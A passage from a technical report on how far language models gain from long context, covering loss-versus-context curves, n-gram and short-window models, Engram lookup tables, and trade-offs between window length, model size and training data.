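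At 100 characters, the models' losses fall within Shannon's bounds. They keep falling up to about 10,000 characters (roughly 2,000 tokens), with no sign of a plateau. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the models agree almost perfectly. The fourth, Scheibner and colleagues' own model, does somewhat worse and improves more slowly, but its curve has much the same shape. Below 100 characters, the models differ considerably, which Scheibner and colleagues find surprising because short-range prediction depends on spelling and grammar. They suggest that training puts little weight on short contexts because it adds up the loss over thousands of tokens.

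Predictability also depends on the type of text. With OLMo 2, poetry is harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia and seems to reach a real plateau. Shannon had also noticed that poetry lowered his reader's scores. Predictions for Wikipedia and web pages keep improving well beyond 1,000 characters, and they improve faster for web pages.

*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* digitizes these curves and fits each with a constant, the loss with unlimited context, plus an excess that shrinks roughly as K^(a−1), where K is the number of tokens of context. The percentages below are estimates from that power law. Each is a share of the fall in loss from one token of context to the longest context tested, which was 4,096 tokens, or 2,048 for poetry.

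| Text, with OLMo 2 1B | Fitted a | Fall from 1 to 10 tokens | Fall from 10 to 100 tokens | Fall beyond 100 tokens | Fitted limit, bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 0.363 | 77% | 18% | 5% | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | 88% | 11% | 1% | 0.69 |
| Poetry (Gutenberg) | 0.331 | 79% | 17% | 4% | 1.20 |

The same calculation for the other three models on web pages puts 2 to 4 percent of the fall beyond 100 tokens. All these numbers are rough. The theory behind the fits is least reliable below about 100 tokens, so the split between the first ten tokens and the next ninety could be quite inaccurate. The Llama and Qwen curves keep falling over the last fivefold increase in context while the fitted curves flatten, so the calculation probably underestimates the share beyond 100 tokens for those two models.

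The gain from longer context can matter even when it is a small part of the total gain from context. For OLMo 2 on web pages, the simplest form of the fitted curve drops by roughly 0.05 bits per character between 100 and 4,096 tokens of preceding text. That is about 0.2 nats per token, enough to lower perplexity by a sixth. To match this, a model with a short window would have to predict better from nearby text.

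Because these fits subtract the limit, they also suggest faster convergence than the exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues do. On web pages, halving the remaining excess over that limit takes only about three times as much context.

### How far the curves reflect the text itself

Since a model's loss is only an upper bound on the conditional entropy, a falling loss doesn't prove that the entropy is falling too. A model that made poor use of 100 characters and good use of 10,000 would show a falling loss even if an ideal predictor gained nothing from the extra text. The four models disagree below 100 characters, so at least some of them are well short of ideal there. Their close agreement beyond 1,000 characters makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation for the falling loss, but all four are transformers trained largely on web text and could share weaknesses.

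Models may also miss patterns in distant text. Scheibner and colleagues tested their own model at intervals during training. Its loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss at long contexts fell much more slowly. Further training, or a better model, might therefore make the curve steeper at long contexts.

A token with 3,000 tokens before it also comes late in its document, where the writing may be easier or harder to predict for reasons other than the amount of preceding text. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (Verma, Tomlin and Klein, 2023) measured loss by position in two collections of English news and one of Arabic. A model given only the previous two words did worse as the articles went on, so later words were harder to predict from the two words before them. GPT-2, a transformer that could use all the preceding text in the article, did much better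 after the opening words. Its loss then levelled off in one collection, kept falling in another and wavered in the third. At least in news, distant text therefore helps more than a plot of loss against position suggests, because part of its benefit offsets the growing difficulty. Nobody has shown that the same is true of the long web pages in C4.

Memorization is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the falling loss. If a page was in a model's training data, the model can predict much of it with near certainty once it has enough of the text to identify the page. The loss would then fall with context even if distant text didn't help with unfamiliar pages. Scheibner and colleagues say their own model was trained on a filtered subset of C4, the collection they used for the main test. They included BBC articles because the dates make it possible to choose text published after a model's training,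 and they report that the loss keeps falling consistently across their data. But the analysis that covers all nine collections stops at 2,000 tokens, and they acknowledge that differences between genres might reflect what was in the models' training data.

Verma and colleagues measured GPT-2's loss on news articles from the Common Crawl web archive that postdate the model's training. The loss drops sharply at first, rises again, and then stays roughly constant. This is weak evidence against a slow improvement over thousands of tokens, because the measurement covers only the first 500 tokens of each article and GPT-2 is an old model.

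### Two explanations for the slow fall

If every character depended only on the last R characters, an ideal predictor would gain nothing from looking back further than R. Scheibner and colleagues find no such cutoff and conclude that direct dependencies extend across nearly 10,000 characters. For example, a contract might define "the Supplier" on page one and name the company again on page four.

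They also describe an alternative in which each document has hidden properties, such as its topic, style or format, that affect every word. If a reader knew those properties, distant words might add nothing. A reader who has to infer them gets a slightly better estimate from each new sentence, so the loss falls slowly.

Both explanations can produce the same curve, but they have different consequences for a short-window model. If only the document's general properties matter, a short description of the document could replace the distant text, but if the model needs a particular company name, the description would be enough only if it happened to include that name.

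*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* turns the second explanation into a calculation. The Random Language Model is a family of artificial languages with randomly weighted grammar rules. To apply it to long contexts, the paper supposes that each document uses its own variant of a shared grammar, in which some rules are switched on and others off. A reader learns the state of a switch, which is one bit of information, the first time the rule appears. The predictor's excess loss after K tokens, in bits per token, is then the expected number of new rules in the next token:

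excess loss = p(K+1) − p(K)

Here p(K) is the number of different rules used in the first K tokens. It grows roughly as K^a because a document increasingly reuses earlier rules, much as new words become rarer later in a book. With a = 0.363, ten times as much text contains only 2.3 times as many different rules. New rules therefore appear less than a quarter as often per token, and the excess loss shrinks by the same factor.

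This reproduces most of the curves closely over a wide range of contexts, but the match is limited evidence for the mechanism. Each fit has three adjustable quantities, and some needed further adjustment by hand. Assuming that a rule provides a twentieth of a bit instead of a whole bit gives equally good fits, but raises the number of hidden grammar symbols from 68 to about 10,000 for OLMo 2 on web pages. A power law would also fit if distant words mattered directly for predicting the next token. For Wikipedia, the fitted a is so close to zero that the excess falls almost as 1/K, as expected from a fixed number of unknown document properties without an ever-growing set of rules.

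Scheibner and colleagues object that if the loss never levels off, less than half a bit of randomness per character, or a handful of bits per word, can remain once the reader knows what kind of document it is. The fitted curves instead level off at between 0.69 and 0.84 bits per character for web pages and Wikipedia. The data don't settle the disagreement, which is about text beyond the measured range. On web pages, the loss drops by only roughly 0.05 bits per character between 100 and 4,096 tokens, and the digitized curves have noise of about 0.02 either way. The continuing fall in the Llama and Qwen curves somewhat favours the objection.

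Scheibner and colleagues find that as the context grows, the model can predict a growing group of tokens almost with certainty. Short contexts don't produce such a group, even though spelling and grammar ought to make some tokens nearly certain. The remaining tokens also become a little more predictable, and the two changes contribute about equally to the fall in average uncertainty. The near-certain tokens could come from names, quotations or boilerplate repeated within a document, but they could also come from pages the model has memorized. A better idea of the topic should make all tokens a little more predictable. The even split therefore can't be read as half repetition and half topic.

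Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without using a language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs d places apart, and calculated how many bits one character gives about the other:

I(d) = Σ Q_d(c,c′)·log₂[Q_d(c,c′) / (Q(c)·Q(c′))]

Q_d is the frequency of a pair of characters at distance d, and Q is the frequency of a single character. With 93 distinct characters and about a billion samples, dependence well below 0.0001 bits is detectable. Most of the dependence disappears within 5 to 10 characters, but a small remainder extends across thousands. On web pages, this remainder shrinks as d^(−0.12), losing only about a quarter of its size with each tenfold increase in distance. On Wikipedia, it is smaller and seems to drop more abruptly beyond 1,000 characters.

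This rules out memorization as the source of the correlations, but Scheibner and colleagues caution that correlations can extend further than direct dependencies. For example, half the pages in a collection might be 10 percent digits and the other half 2 percent, with the digits scattered at random. Finding a digit then makes it more likely that the page has many digits, and therefore that any other character on it is a digit too. The dependence is about 0.0005 bits at every distance, well above the detection limit, although no character on a page influences any other. The remainder in C4 fades so slowly that it looks a lot like the effect of such a mixture.

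A more direct test is to give the model information about the document in advance. Verma and colleagues trained one version of GPT-2 on news articles with their titles and another on articles without them. The title made the opening words much easier to predict, but after 100 words the advantage was marginal. Further training on the same kind of news also helped most at the beginning of an article. Much of the early improvement therefore seems to come from identifying the kind of document. The results are weaker evidence about the slow improvement over thousands of tokens, because a title describes an article only roughly, and a more detailed description might help for longer.

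The two explanations also become harder to distinguish as the description of the document gets more detailed. If the hidden properties of a document include which people it mentions and which phrases it repeats, estimating them amounts to remembering the text. Researchers could test how much detail the model uses by replacing the distant part of a document with a different text by the same author on the same subject. If the loss hardly changed, a general description would be enough. The model would have been using the particular words in the original text if the tokens it had predicted with near certainty became uncertain again.

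## Models that see only the last few words

The fairest way to test how well the last few words predict the next token is to use a model built for a short window. The earliest such models counted word sequences. Later ones were neural networks, and in 2026 several developers added a short-window component to large transformers.

### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. To predict what follows "as a matter of", a 5-gram model finds every occurrence of those four words in its training text and calculates how often "fact" comes next. If the four words never occur together, the model can drop the first and try again with the remaining three. This is called backoff.

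As sequences get longer, most soon become too rare to count reliably, and the tables of counts take up a lot of space. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate that a table of all 5-grams in 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. They instead sorted every position in the training text by the text that starts there, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the sorted list. A program can then count a phrase of any length by finding its first and last entries, which takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Their model, the ∞-gram, predicts from the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the training text.

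They tested the ∞-gram on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, using 360 billion tokens for the counts. To keep the test fair, they first removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test set. The ∞-gram gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. Even with this much text to search, the longest match was no more than six tokens for at least half of the tokens.

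Accuracy was above 75 percent when at least 15 preceding tokens matched. Matches that long probably come largely from quotations, licences and other copied text, so they are weak evidence that 15 tokens are usually enough.

The ∞-gram has no useful perplexity of its own. For more than half of the tokens, it puts all the probability on a single candidate, and about a quarter of those candidates are wrong. The loss on each wrong one is infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed its probabilities with those of a neural model:

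p = λ · p_∞-gram + (1 − λ) · p_neural

They chose one value of λ for the single-candidate cases and another for the rest. With counts from 1.8 trillion tokens of text, the mixture lowered the test perplexity of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 4.65 to 3.95, a drop of 0.16 nats per token. It lowered the 13-billion-parameter version's perplexity from 5.43 to 4.42, which is better than the 70-billion-parameter model alone. Counts from the Pile improved GPT-J by 0.11 nats, even though GPT-J was trained on the Pile.

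In these mixtures, the counts depend only on text that precedes the token, usually just the last few tokens, which the neural model also receives. The improvement therefore comes mainly from a better record of what tends to follow those tokens. This is a first sign that large transformers don't use all the information in nearby text. However, the mixture doesn't generate better text. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the ∞-gram sometimes proposed completely irrelevant tokens, which made the generated text digress.

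In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how often short counting rules can reproduce a transformer's predictions. Each rule uses at most the last seven tokens, and it keeps each token, ignores it, or replaces it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those exact words in the training text, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". For each context, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule and the transformer agreed on the most likely next token 79 percent of the time on TinyStories and 68 percent of the time on Wikipedia.

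These percentages overstate how well seven tokens predict the next one. Nguyen chose among hundreds of rules after seeing the transformer's prediction, and which rule matches it may depend on text much further back. Suppose a story has mentioned a locked box, and the latest words are "she opened the". One rule might favour "door" and another "box". If the transformer predicts "box" because of the earlier mention, the second rule will match it without using that mention. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation of them. Agreement on the top choice also doesn't show how close the rules and the transformer would be in average loss.

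The rules are more informative about how transformers learn. Early in training, a transformer's predictions move closer to those of rules of every length. Later they move away from rules that use only one or two tokens but keep getting closer to rules that use more. Kaplan and colleagues tracked the loss at different positions and also found that their model learned short-range patterns before longer-range ones.

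### A neural network with a fifteen-word window

In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural model that could apply what it learned from "the tired dog" to "the weary dog", which a table of counts can't do. The model learns a vector for each word, joins the vectors of the last few words end to end, and passes the result through a feed-forward network that predicts the next word. It has no attention, and earlier words don't affect the prediction.

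Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, rebuilt this design with modern methods and compared it with a transformer of about the same size. They increased the number of layers from one to 16 and the window from five words to 15. They also tried adding a summary of the text before the window, either a plain average of its word vectors or a learned weighting of them. The table gives their results on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which the tokens are whole words.

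| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Loss, nats per word | Gap to the transformer, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 design | 32 million | 216 | 5.38 | 2.16 |
| Modernised, window only | 146 million | 41.9 | 3.74 | 0.52 |
| With a plain average of earlier text | 148 million | 37.7 | 3.63 | 0.41 |
| With a learned summary of earlier text | 148 million | 31.7 | 3.46 | 0.24 |
| Transformer | 148 million | 25.0 | 3.22 | 0 |

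Modernising the 2003 model removed 1.64 nats of its 2.16-nat deficit without giving it any distant text, so most of the deficit had little to do with its short window. Size alone would not have been enough, because a 221-million-parameter version of the old design still had a perplexity of 128. When Sun and Iyyer removed the residual connections (the direct paths that carry each layer's input past it) from their best version, its perplexity rose from 31.7 to 660. When they instead used an older optimisation method, it rose to 418.5.

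The remaining gap of 0.52 nats is still large, since it means the transformer typically gives the correct word about 1.7 times the probability that the window-only model does. The learned summary closes just over half of this gap, and the plain average of word vectors closes about a fifth. The plain average discards word order, so it can convey little more than the topic and vocabulary of the earlier text. Even a very crude description of distant text therefore provides some of its benefit, as we would expect if distant text helps partly by revealing what kind of document it belongs to.

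In these comparisons, the transformer has more text as well as a different design. To separate the two effects, Sun and Iyyer trained both kinds of model on inputs cut to between 3 and 50 words, with no summary of earlier text. The feed-forward model was better with fewer than about 20 words. Its perplexity fell from 87 with three words to about 40 with 50, an improvement of nearly 0.8 nats. Its gains levelled off before 50 words, while the transformer's perplexity kept falling.

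That plateau reflects a limit of the feed-forward model rather than of English, because the transformer used the same 50 words to make better predictions. The likely cause is that the feed-forward model has separate weights for each position in the window, so whatever it learns about a word five places back, it has to learn again for the same word six places back. A transformer applies the same matrices at every position.

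The two models differ far more on words that depend on the wider passage. The LAMBADA test set consists of passages from novels whose final word a reader can predict only from the longer context. The transformer predicted 30.6 percent of these words correctly and the feed-forward model 0.4 percent, even with its learned summary. On a control set without this requirement, the scores were much closer, at 35.8 and 30.5 percent.

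This failure barely affects average loss. On LAMBADA's general text, the feed-forward model's perplexity was 44.5 and the transformer's was 41.8, a difference of only 0.06 nats. The test set contains only words that need the wider passage, so the score of 0.4 percent doesn't measure how common such words are. But it shows that a summary that recovers half of the loss gap on Wikipedia can be almost useless for retrieving a particular word.

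The size of the gap in loss also depends on the training data. On WikiText-2, a much smaller collection of Wikipedia articles, the gap was 0.03 nats. This fits Cagnetta and colleagues' argument that a model needs a lot of data to learn how distant text affects the next token. But the models for WikiText-2 were also smaller, and Sun and Iyyer suspected that they had done too little to prevent the models from overfitting. On another dataset, each token is a single character, so a window of a few tokens covers much less text. There, the feed-forward model's loss was 1.63 bits per character and the transformer's was 1.12.

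Sun and Iyyer then combined the two designs by replacing only the transformer's first attention layer with the feed-forward model's joined-up window. This lowered the transformer's perplexity on WikiText-103 from 25.0 to 24.1, or by 0.04 nats. Restricting the first layer's attention to the previous five words worked equally well there. Both changes also raised the LAMBADA score, to about 32 percent, so concentrating on nearby words in one layer did not weaken the model's use of distant ones. Restricting attention to nearby words in every layer brought no improvement.

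### Where an eight-token model wins

Kaplan and colleagues' eight-token transformers also beat more general 1,024-token models on the first few tokens of an input. The largest of those models had about 1.5 billion parameters, so this can look like evidence that context and size matter less than people think.

At the fifth token of an input, a model limited to eight tokens and a long-input model both have four preceding tokens to work with. At the 500th, the long-input model has 499, while the eight-token model has at most eight. The eight-token model predicts better only in the first case, where both have the same text, so its advantage can't come from needing less text. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the advantage to short-input models being able to devote all their capacity to the early tokens. These models probably also benefit from more practice on early tokens, since fewer than 1 percent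 of the positions in a 1,024-token input have fewer than eight tokens before them.

Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a model of fixed size, the loss falls roughly as a power of the token's position in the input. Each doubling of the position therefore lowers the loss by about the same percentage, whether from 8 tokens to 16 or from 512 to 1,024, although the second step takes 64 times as many extra tokens. They suggested that this pattern might come from correlations in language that fade as a power of distance, or from something more general about the architecture and its training.

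The loss of larger models also falls faster over the early positions. Kaplan and colleagues took this to mean that larger models are better at detecting patterns from little context. If so, extra parameters could make up for some missing text, though they could not bring the average loss below the conditional entropy of the next token given the text the model sees. These curves don't show how much extra parameters could help, because the models were trained mainly to predict tokens at later positions.

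The curves suggest that the 1,024-token models had room to improve on nearby text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that much larger models trained on long inputs should do better. Another option, which takes less compute, is to give a large model a separate component for the last few tokens.

### Lookup tables in large transformers

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek describe such a component, called Engram. It revives the n-gram table but stores learned vectors instead of counts.

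For each position in the text, the model takes the last two tokens and the last three, after merging tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation. The roughly 99,000 tokens that remain can form almost 10 billion pairs, too many to give each its own row in a table. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions for each length. Each function turns a sequence into a row number in its own fixed-size table. Two different pairs may share a row in one table, but they are unlikely to share one in all eight. The model joins the vectors from these rows into a single memory vector.

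The memory vector is the same every time those tokens occur, whatever the rest of the text is about. To correct for this, a gate compares it with the current token's vector, which already contains information from attention:

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the current token's vector and k is a key computed from the memory vector, both normalised, and d is the number of entries in each. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, called the gate. The model multiplies the retrieved content by the gate before adding it to the current token's vector. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the gate suppresses retrieved content that conflicts with the context. A small convolution then mixes in the results from three, six and nine positions earlier, so the content Engram looks up depends on at most the last 12 tokens.

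Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Both were mixture-of-experts models, in which every layer has many small feed-forward networks, or experts, and each token uses only a few of them. In one model, they replaced some of the experts with Engram tables holding 5.7 billion parameters. That model had a loss of 1.622 nats, compared with 1.634 for the model without the tables.

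An improvement of 0.012 nats lowers perplexity by about 1.2 percent. That is much less than the roughly 0.2 nats per token that OLMo 2 gained from context beyond 100 tokens, although the models and texts differ. But the tables gave the model no additional text. The ordinary transformer, with nearly 27 billion parameters, already had access to the same two or three tokens and used them slightly less effectively.

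There is also a limit to how much lookup can replace. In smaller experiments at fixed total size, the best results came from taking 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that a token doesn't normally use and moving them from experts to tables. Moving about 60 percent only matched the model without tables.

### What lookup takes over and what it leaves to attention

Cheng and colleagues argue that table lookup can replace routine work in a transformer's early layers. To interpret the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales", a transformer has to combine several tokens. An earlier study they cite found that, in one model, the vector for "Wales" first corresponded to the country, then to the title, and only by the sixth layer to the person. A table can supply a vector for the whole phrase immediately. Consistent with this, the vectors in the fifth layer of the Engram model were most similar to those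 in about the twelfth layer of the model without Engram. A single table worked best in the second layer, where the gate could use context from one round of attention.

Engram's gates often opened at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". Cheng and colleagues displayed only the gates that showed this pattern most clearly, so these examples of what the tables can do don't show how often they do it.

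A more systematic test switched off the tables in the finished model. Scores on tests of factual knowledge fell to between 29 and 44 percent of their original level, while scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided, stayed at 81 to 93 percent. The model seems to rely mostly on the tables for facts about a phrase that hold wherever it appears, and mostly on attention for information specific to the document.

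The test shows less clearly where the model stores its facts. If later layers learned to recall Diana's biography only after the tables had identified her, removing the tables would also keep the model from recalling facts stored in those layers. Cheng and colleagues warn that the results may be noisy because the model never trained without its tables.

If tables handle set phrases, attention might have more capacity left for distant text. To test this, the researchers trained both models further on inputs of 32,768 tokens. To make the comparison fair, they started from an earlier version of the Engram model whose loss matched the other model's. In a needle test with several facts to find, accuracy was 84.2 percent without Engram and 97.0 percent with it. On a task that requires following the values of variables through a long text, accuracy was 77.0 percent without Engram and 87.2 percent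 with it. With a single fact to find, the Engram model did slightly worse, at 97.6 percent compared with 100 percent.

These differences are large for models with equal average loss, and they suggest that better handling of the last three tokens can improve the use of text thousands of tokens away. The explanation is less certain than the result, because Cheng and colleagues didn't directly measure whether attention had shifted to distant text, and the extra effective depth could have helped by itself.

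Other developers have found similar benefits and limits. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model from the Chinese company Meituan with 68.5 billion parameters, 46 percent of them in n-gram tables. It beat a model of the same size with more experts and no tables on 9 of 11 tests. The researchers advise against putting more than half of a model's parameters in tables, and found that sequences of up to three to five tokens worked best.

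They also found that the advantage shrank noticeably in models with more than 20 of their double-sized layers. This would make sense if tables mainly do work that early layers would otherwise do, since a deep model has more layers available for that work. The researchers instead suggest that, because LongCat-Flash-Lite adds the looked-up vectors only at the input, their contribution fades as later layers add more to the token's vector.

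The tables are large but slow the model only slightly. The tokens alone determine which rows are needed, so the computer can identify them before the model reaches that layer and fetch them from ordinary memory instead of the scarcer memory on the AI chip. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a table with 100 billion parameters slowed generation by less than 3 percent.

This has made very large tables practical. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of its language network. Its tables cover sequences of two, three and four tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion parameters in tables and 125 billion elsewhere. Its tables cover only sequences of two and three tokens, according to *Millie 2* (2026).

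*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that as the Qwen team enlarged the n-gram vocabulary, the loss kept falling but accuracy on other tasks levelled off. Average loss can therefore exaggerate the value of better local prediction, and it can also hide a failure to use distant text.

None of these experiments tests whether a few tokens are enough, because every model with tables also has layers that can use much earlier text. Those layers also do most of the processing of nearby text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can look up a sequence of four tokens, but it has sliding-window attention in every layer, and it needs attention to connect a verb to a subject ten words earlier.

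## Trading context length against model size and training data

A developer who shortens a model's context window could try to make up for the missing text with more parameters or more training data. This can work for average loss while the model is small, but the extra parameters or data needed increase steeply as models get better. A longer window doesn't always improve a model, since training on longer inputs can make it worse at predicting from short ones.

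### Whether larger models gain more from context

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, started from Meta's Llama 2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters and a context window of 4,096 tokens. They trained them on another 400 billion tokens, this time in inputs of 16,384 or 32,768 tokens. The loss of the resulting models fell with the context length c roughly as

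L(c) = (α/c)^β + γ

Here γ is the loss that would remain with unlimited context, and (α/c)^β is the part that more context can remove. For the 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the context multiplies the removable part by about 0.7, so β is about 0.5. Halving the removable part takes nearly four times as much context. In the curves for OLMo 2 on web pages, it takes about three times as much. If the removable part were 0.10 nats at 4,096 tokens, it would be 0.07 at 8,192 and 0.034 at 32,768.

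Newer models have curves of the same shape. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, fitted a constant plus a power law to the loss of Llama 3.1 on web text. The same kind of curve also fitted well on documents containing words that Meta's filters use to remove offensive pages from the training data. If the filters worked, the model had never seen these documents, so memorization can't fully explain why loss keeps falling with context.

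The fitted β is larger for larger models, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that larger models use context more effectively. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had found that model size made almost no difference over a shorter range of context. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of an input minus the loss at the 50th. After training had produced attention heads that continue repeated sequences, the score was about −0.4 nats for both small and large models.

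These results are compatible. A constant score means that a large model's advantage over a small one is about the same at token 50 as at token 500, so the large model has gained most of its lead by token 50. This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' observation that the loss of larger models falls faster over the early positions. By contrast, the exponent β is the rate at which the removable loss shrinks in proportion to what is left, so it doesn't give the number of nats left.

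In the following example, with invented numbers, two models have the same in-context learning score but different exponents.

| Removable loss, nats | Model with β = 0.4 | Model with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At token 50 | 0.665 | 0.585 |
| At token 500 | 0.265 | 0.185 |
| At token 32,000 | 0.050 | 0.023 |

Both models improve by 0.4 nats between tokens 50 and 500. After that, the model with the larger exponent β gains less, 0.16 nats compared with 0.21, because it has less left to gain. So a larger β doesn't prove that bigger models benefit more from very long inputs. If context helps models of all sizes about equally, but each extra parameter helps a large model less than a small one, larger models should need more extra parameters to make up for lost context.

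The benefit of a longer context also depends on whether the model can use distant text. Llama 2 encodes each token's position by rotating its query and key vectors through angles that depend on that position, which weakens attention to distant tokens. Even after training on long inputs, Xiong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model couldn't reliably repeat the first sentence of an input longer than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. Slowing the rotation fixed this and, on inputs of 32,768 tokens, lowered perplexity from 6.548 to 6.323 on books and from 6.816 to 6.780 on web pages.

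Those improvements are 0.035 nats for books and 0.005 nats for web pages. They roughly measure how much a model of this size gains from text more than about 5,000 tokens back, though the new encoding may also have changed how the model treats nearby text. Because books benefited about seven times as much as web pages, the trade-off between context length and parameter count has to be estimated separately for each kind of text.

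### How many parameters a shorter window costs

In *Memorizing Transformers*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022) gave a transformer a memory of keys and values from earlier in the document, and one of its layers looked up the entries that best matched the current query. A model with 8,000 tokens in memory reached the same perplexity as an ordinary transformer with five times as many parameters. The test collections included mathematical papers, code and formal proofs, which reuse names and definitions a lot, so the same memory would probably make up for fewer parameters in ordinary prose.

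Xiong and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison on tasks about long documents. They cut each prompt to 16,384 tokens, or to the model's own limit if that was lower, so the original Llama 2 70B received at most 4,096 tokens.

| Test | Llama 2 70B, up to 4,096 tokens | Long-input 13B, up to 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Qasper (questions about research papers) | 27.5 | 31.2 |
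| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 53.0 | 57.6 |
| QMSum (summaries of meetings) | 11.9 | 15.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions without a document) | 68.9 | 60.1 |

On the four document tasks, longer prompts made up for the 13-billion-parameter model having less than a fifth of the larger model's parameters. The larger model was still well ahead on MMLU, which tests knowledge and reasoning with short questions. The smaller model had received 400 billion extra training tokens, so its advantage on documents doesn't come only from its context window, although extra training can't supply the contents of a document that fall outside the window.

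For average loss, a rough exchange rate follows from a published fit of loss to model size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the loss of a transformer with N parameters and D training tokens as

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With the training data fixed, more parameters reduce only the middle term. Call its current value g. If a shorter window adds Δ nats, the number of parameters has to grow by a factor of

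(g/(g − Δ))^(1/0.34)

When Δ is as large as g, no number of parameters is enough. The factors below are estimates made for this report, and nobody has tested them with real short-window models.

| Loss added by the shorter window | 1 billion parameters (g = 0.35) | 7 billion (g = 0.18) | 70 billion (g = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.05 nats | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 15 times |
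| 0.2 nats | 12 times | no number | no number |

The loss in the last row roughly equals what OLMo 2, with 1 billion parameters, gained on web pages from the text between 100 and 4,096 tokens back. By this estimate, a model of that size with a 100-token window would need to grow to about 12 billion parameters to make up for the missing text. A model that starts with more than roughly 5 billion parameters couldn't make up the same loss by growing. More data alone wouldn't be enough either for a model already trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, because its data term is only 0.16 nats.

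Matching the gain from text beyond about 5,000 tokens takes a much smaller increase in model size. A 7-billion-parameter model would need nearly twice as many parameters to match the 0.035 nats that Xiong and colleagues' model gained on books, and about a tenth more to match the 0.005 nats gained on web pages.

The choice of fit matters a great deal. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier formula, (8.8 × 10^13/N)^0.076, has no constant term, so the predicted loss keeps falling as the model grows. This formula gives a factor of only 3 for the 1-billion-parameter model in the last row, and 5 for the 70-billion-parameter one. It can't hold for arbitrarily large models, since it would eventually put their loss below the entropy of the text, but it might be more accurate over the range of model sizes that developers can afford.

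Both formulas also describe models that keep their full window. Extra parameters could help a short-window model more, because it uses them only on nearby text, but they would help less as its loss approached the conditional entropy at its window length. Loss per token also depends on the vocabulary, which differs between OLMo 2 and the models used in the fit. The estimate is better evidence for the general pattern, that lost context is harder to make up for in larger models, than for any single entry in the table.

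### Longer training inputs and short tests

The calculations so far assume that a longer window never makes predictions worse. That is true for an ideal predictor, but a trained model has to learn to use or ignore the extra text, and training on long inputs changes what else it learns.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained transformers with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on books from Project Gutenberg. They kept only books of at least 65,536 tokens, so that a longer context window would contain more of the same book rather than unrelated text. Each model made four passes through 2.5 billion tokens, for a total of 10 billion. The windows ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens, and every run had the same number of training steps and tokens per step.

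At all four sizes, performance improved as the window grew, then declined. Average loss on three collections of text was lowest with a window of about 8,192 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was highest at about 2,048. The same pattern appeared with two other ways of encoding positions.

However, the test inputs were far shorter than most of the training windows.

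| Test | Average length in tokens | Best training window |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (news text) | 28 | 512 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 65 | 2,048 |
| LAMBADA (passages from novels) | 88 | 2,048 |
| SuperGLUE | 135 | 2,048 |
| WikiSPAN (Wikipedia passages) | 504 | 8,192 |

A model trained with a 32,768-token window could use only a tiny part of it on any of these tests, so we can't tell from the results whether it would predict the middle of a long novel worse than a model trained with an 8,192-token window. The tests measure how well models trained on long inputs handle short ones, which matters in practice because many prompts are short. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that the best window was between 15 and 32 times the average test length in all five cases. This is a loose rule of thumb, because there were only five tests and the window sizes doubled at each step.

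*SkyLadder* (2025) describes a similar experiment on web pages, with models of 120 million to 1 billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens, using windows of 512 to 16,384 tokens. Shorter windows gave lower perplexity across the whole range. But the researchers calculated perplexity with a 512-token window for every model, so that all had the same amount of text. This fairly compares how well the models predict from 512 tokens, but it doesn't measure any benefit from longer windows at test time.

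Most web pages are much shorter than 16,384 tokens, so a long training input usually contains several unrelated pages. The researchers tried putting similar pages together and preventing attention from crossing page boundaries, but shorter windows still performed better. Blocking attention between pages gave the best results at every input length, possibly because it shortens the context. With this blocking, fewer than 1 percent of tokens in 8,000-token inputs had a context that long.

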